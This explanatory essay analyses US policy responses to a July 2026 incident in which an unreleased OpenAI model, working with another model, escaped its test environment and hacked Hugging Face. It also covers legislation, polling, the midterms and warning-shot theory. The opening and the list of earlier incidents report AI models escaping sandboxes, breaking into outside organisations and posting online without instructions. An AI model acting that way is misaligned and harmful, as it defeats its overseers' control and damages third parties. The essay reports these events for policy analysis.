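In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, the model worked with another OpenAI model to get out of its isolated test environment and onto the internet. It then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's report dates the attack to July 11–13. After the news, Anthropic reviewed its records and found three similar incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations.

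Officials and companies responded within weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | Proposed laws |
| August 3 | Leaders of a House subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general write to OpenAI | Inquiries |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and testing | Companies' own decisions |
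| September 25 | OpenAI has paused most other work on its most capable models after a further incident | Company's own decision |
| September 29 | Trump and six technology companies sign a safety accord | Voluntary promise |
| September 30 | An official confirms that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies | Inquiry |

None of these steps created a binding rule. The 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, demanded that OpenAI preserve its data about the incident, and the House subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The White House accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it.

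The pauses were probably the biggest sacrifice the companies made in response. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic stopped external cyber tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. AI companies compete fiercely, so giving up even a few weeks suggests real concern. However, each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

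Some of the steps in the table would have happened without the break-in. Axios reported that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had released on June 4. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk. The sponsors also wanted to spare companies from differing state rules.

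The AI Kill Switch Act has a closer link to the incident, since Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require the largest AI developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others, whereas this attack began in a test of an unreleased model. Perhaps Lieu and Moran had written most of the bill before they knew the details.

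### Incidents that got little response

AI systems had already taken part in serious attacks before July. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several:

- In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records.
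- In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so.
- On July 1, security researchers described what may have been the first ransomware attack that AI carried out from start to finish.

The first of these led to a congressional hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. The others drew little reaction from Washington. The Mexican attack probably did more harm than the one on Hugging Face, so the amount of damage can't explain the difference. The essay suggests that people noticed the July incident because it made a good story and the AI companies said it mattered. The Mythos escape, by contrast, was described deep in a 244-page technical document.

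The July attack was also more serious in one way, because OpenAI's model found and used a previously unknown software flaw. And officials may have been reacting to the accumulation of incidents, of which July's was only the latest.

This makes it harder to test whether officials wait for vivid events before making policy. If we call an event vivid only after officials respond to it, the theory can't be wrong. Testing it requires an independent measure of vividness, such as the amount of news coverage in the first few days, that we could use to predict which incidents will prompt action. Even then, companies can influence the coverage by choosing how to announce an incident.

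### The alarm of September 2026

Congress paid most attention in mid-September, about eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned publicly because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger had given his estimate of more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also just called for the industry to slow its progress, and Altman had agreed.

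Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes lawmakers' concern to these "dire warnings from industry". This is some evidence that warnings can prompt action without a disaster. Hubinger's estimate was part of the news, but so were a resignation and companies' unusual requests to be slowed down. The July incident may also have partly prompted the companies' warnings. Congress's usual August break could explain part of the delay.

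The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control.

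None of this produced a law before the election. Republican senator John Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill by then "would be impossible". He was seeking unanimous consent for a kill switch that companies would control. By September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Trump and the companies signed their voluntary accord the same day.

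Opponents of new rules gave different reasons. Trump called the issue a "hoax", which sounds as if he treats the risk as zero. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, but he also said the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Someone who accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe could still share his worry about China. Other Republicans cited the crowded calendar. A low perceived probability may have made these objections more persuasive, but it's unclear from the public statements how much it mattered.

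### More attention, little change in belief

In October 2026, Reuters/Ipsos found that 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and threaten humankind. The figure had been about the same in August 2025, before the Hugging Face attack and all the earlier incidents listed above.

This suggests that few people who had considered such a disaster impossible changed their minds after the incidents. But the survey question was only whether AI *could* threaten humankind. Someone who raised her estimate from 5% to 20% after the break-in would have said yes both times. The incidents could therefore have made people think a catastrophe was much more likely without changing the 62%.

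On another Reuters/Ipsos question, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll covered 1,277 adults. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more roughly one time in ten.

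Support for slowing AI down hasn't clearly grown since 2023 either. In the September poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% bad. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour of a pause and 25% against. Opposition looks weaker now, but the questions differ, and it is easier to call a slowdown "a good thing" than to support a pause.

Public attention seems to have changed more. In September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in a November exit poll considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That is a big change from June 2025, when people ranked AI low among the country's problems, although the exit poll didn't ask voters to rank issues and combined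 AI with data centres.

A legislature can respond to a rise in attention even if beliefs stay the same. If 62% of voters already thought that AI could threaten humankind but few of them based their vote on it, politicians had little reason to act. When more voters began to care about the issue, the same belief could affect an election. Birkland also stresses this effect on the agenda in his work on focusing events.

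### Data centres and the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Many winning candidates had promised to regulate AI, but often because of its effects on their own districts. WilmerHale mentions job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres.

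Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 Americans, in which 65% opposed building a data centre in their community. When the researchers asked for their reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed general distrust of AI or the industry.

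The break-in can't have created this opposition, because Gallup had found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their own community. The threshold heuristic could help explain why voters cared more about data centres than about extinction. A family living next to a data centre can be almost certain of the noise, so its probability is far above any threshold. But they would also care about the noise if they reasoned by expected value, and they can do something about it by voting in a local election.

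It is hard to say how many votes the issue moved. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication had records of promoting AI. But Republicans in Congress supported data centres more than Democrats did, so any bad election for Republicans would have removed many of AI's supporters. Voters were also unhappy about living costs, corruption and Trump. The August survey is somewhat better evidence, because opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology.

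*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that groups with ample industry funding that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

### Where the law stood in early December

On December 2, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). House Republicans hoped to pass the FRONTIER Act before Democrats took over on January 3, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Trahan was rewriting the bill so that states could keep stronger laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November.

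The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". "Imminent" is a demanding threshold. An official who believed that AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 probably couldn't use the power on that basis, because the estimate doesn't specify a model or a date. She would need evidence such as a dangerous test result.

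A more drastic bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency could protect the public. It comes closest to what the most worried researchers want, but it has little chance of becoming law while Trump is president. Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. They would need four Republican senators just to end a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by prolonging debate.

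Congress can investigate without the president's agreement. House Democrats have asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. If the caucus works, some members will already have bills to promote when the next break-in happens.

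The AI legislation with the best chance of passing soon was a response to a different vivid event. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia makes most of the chips that power advanced AI, and members of both parties wanted to use the annual defence bill to tighten controls on chip sales to China. On December 3, an advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

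Lawmakers had already written several of the chip bills before the scandal gave them a reason to act. The bills would slow China's access to chips, which might affect the risk of an AI catastrophe, but lawmakers didn't propose them out of fear of one. An event can therefore speed up AI policy without making anyone take a small probability of catastrophe more seriously.

### Whether a warning shot would be enough

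People who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about whether a warning shot would lead to an adequate response. Optimists point to the Chernobyl nuclear explosion in April 1986. Within five months, governments had negotiated two binding treaties, one on telling neighbours about nuclear accidents and one on helping each other afterwards. AI risk seems abstract to most officials, so a serious AI accident could similarly make it feel real.

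Chernobyl had several advantages as a warning. Its cause was clear, the fallout crossed borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts who could draft a treaty that both sides in the Cold War would trust. The Fukushima disaster received the same maximum severity rating in 2011, yet it led only to a non-binding international plan. Covid-19 killed many millions of people, but governments have done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic.

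The treaty that saved the ozone layer also depended on earlier work. Scientists warned in 1974 that common chemicals could destroy ozone, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. After researchers discovered an ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed within two years to limit the chemicals. By then the United Nations had laid the diplomatic groundwork, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes.

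An AI incident could be much harder to interpret as a warning. If someone used AI to design a virus, investigators might never discover that AI was involved, just as scientists still can't agree on where Covid-19 came from. Governments might respond to a successful cyberattack by buying more AI for defence, and generals might respond to a devastating new weapon by developing AI faster. If the damage grows gradually, people may get used to it, as they seem to have done with the hacking incidents before July 2026.

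A warning shot could also come too late. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous AI system will exist in three years, and that governments need two years to agree on and enforce limits even if they respond very well. The warning shot would then be useful only if it happened in the first year. If it is equally likely to happen at any time before the system exists, the chance of that is one in three. Preparing a response in advance would improve the odds. Cutting the two years to one would double the chance to two in three.

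Others think governments can act without a warning shot. They argue that leaders usually survive the disasters they fail to prevent, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too, and that once leaders understand this, they should treat AI as seriously as the threat of war. Governments recognised the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one. Concern about AI has also grown without a catastrophe, and job losses could add to the political pressure.

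In the nuclear example, the American government did respond to the danger, but it did so by racing to build a bomb. Johnson's worry about losing to China is a similar reaction. Leaders must also believe that AI threatens them personally, and Trump's "hoax" posts suggest that warnings from the industry's own chief executives may not be enough to convince them.

The laws in Europe, California, New York and Illinois support the view that governments can act before a catastrophe. But the state laws mostly require companies to disclose their plans and report incidents, which is far less than many who hold this view think is necessary. The Hugging Face attack met some of the conditions that helped after Chernobyl. Its cause was clear, and Congress had draft bills ready. But it didn't disrupt ordinary people's lives, and the president opposed new rules.

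By early December, less than five months had passed since the attack. Congress took about 17 months to pass its oil spill law after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, so it is too early to conclude that the attack has failed to produce legislation. WilmerHale and the National Law Review both suggest that another major incident could make a broad law more likely. If Congress passes one in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the attack contributed, because the new majority voting for it owes some of its seats to anger about electricity bills.
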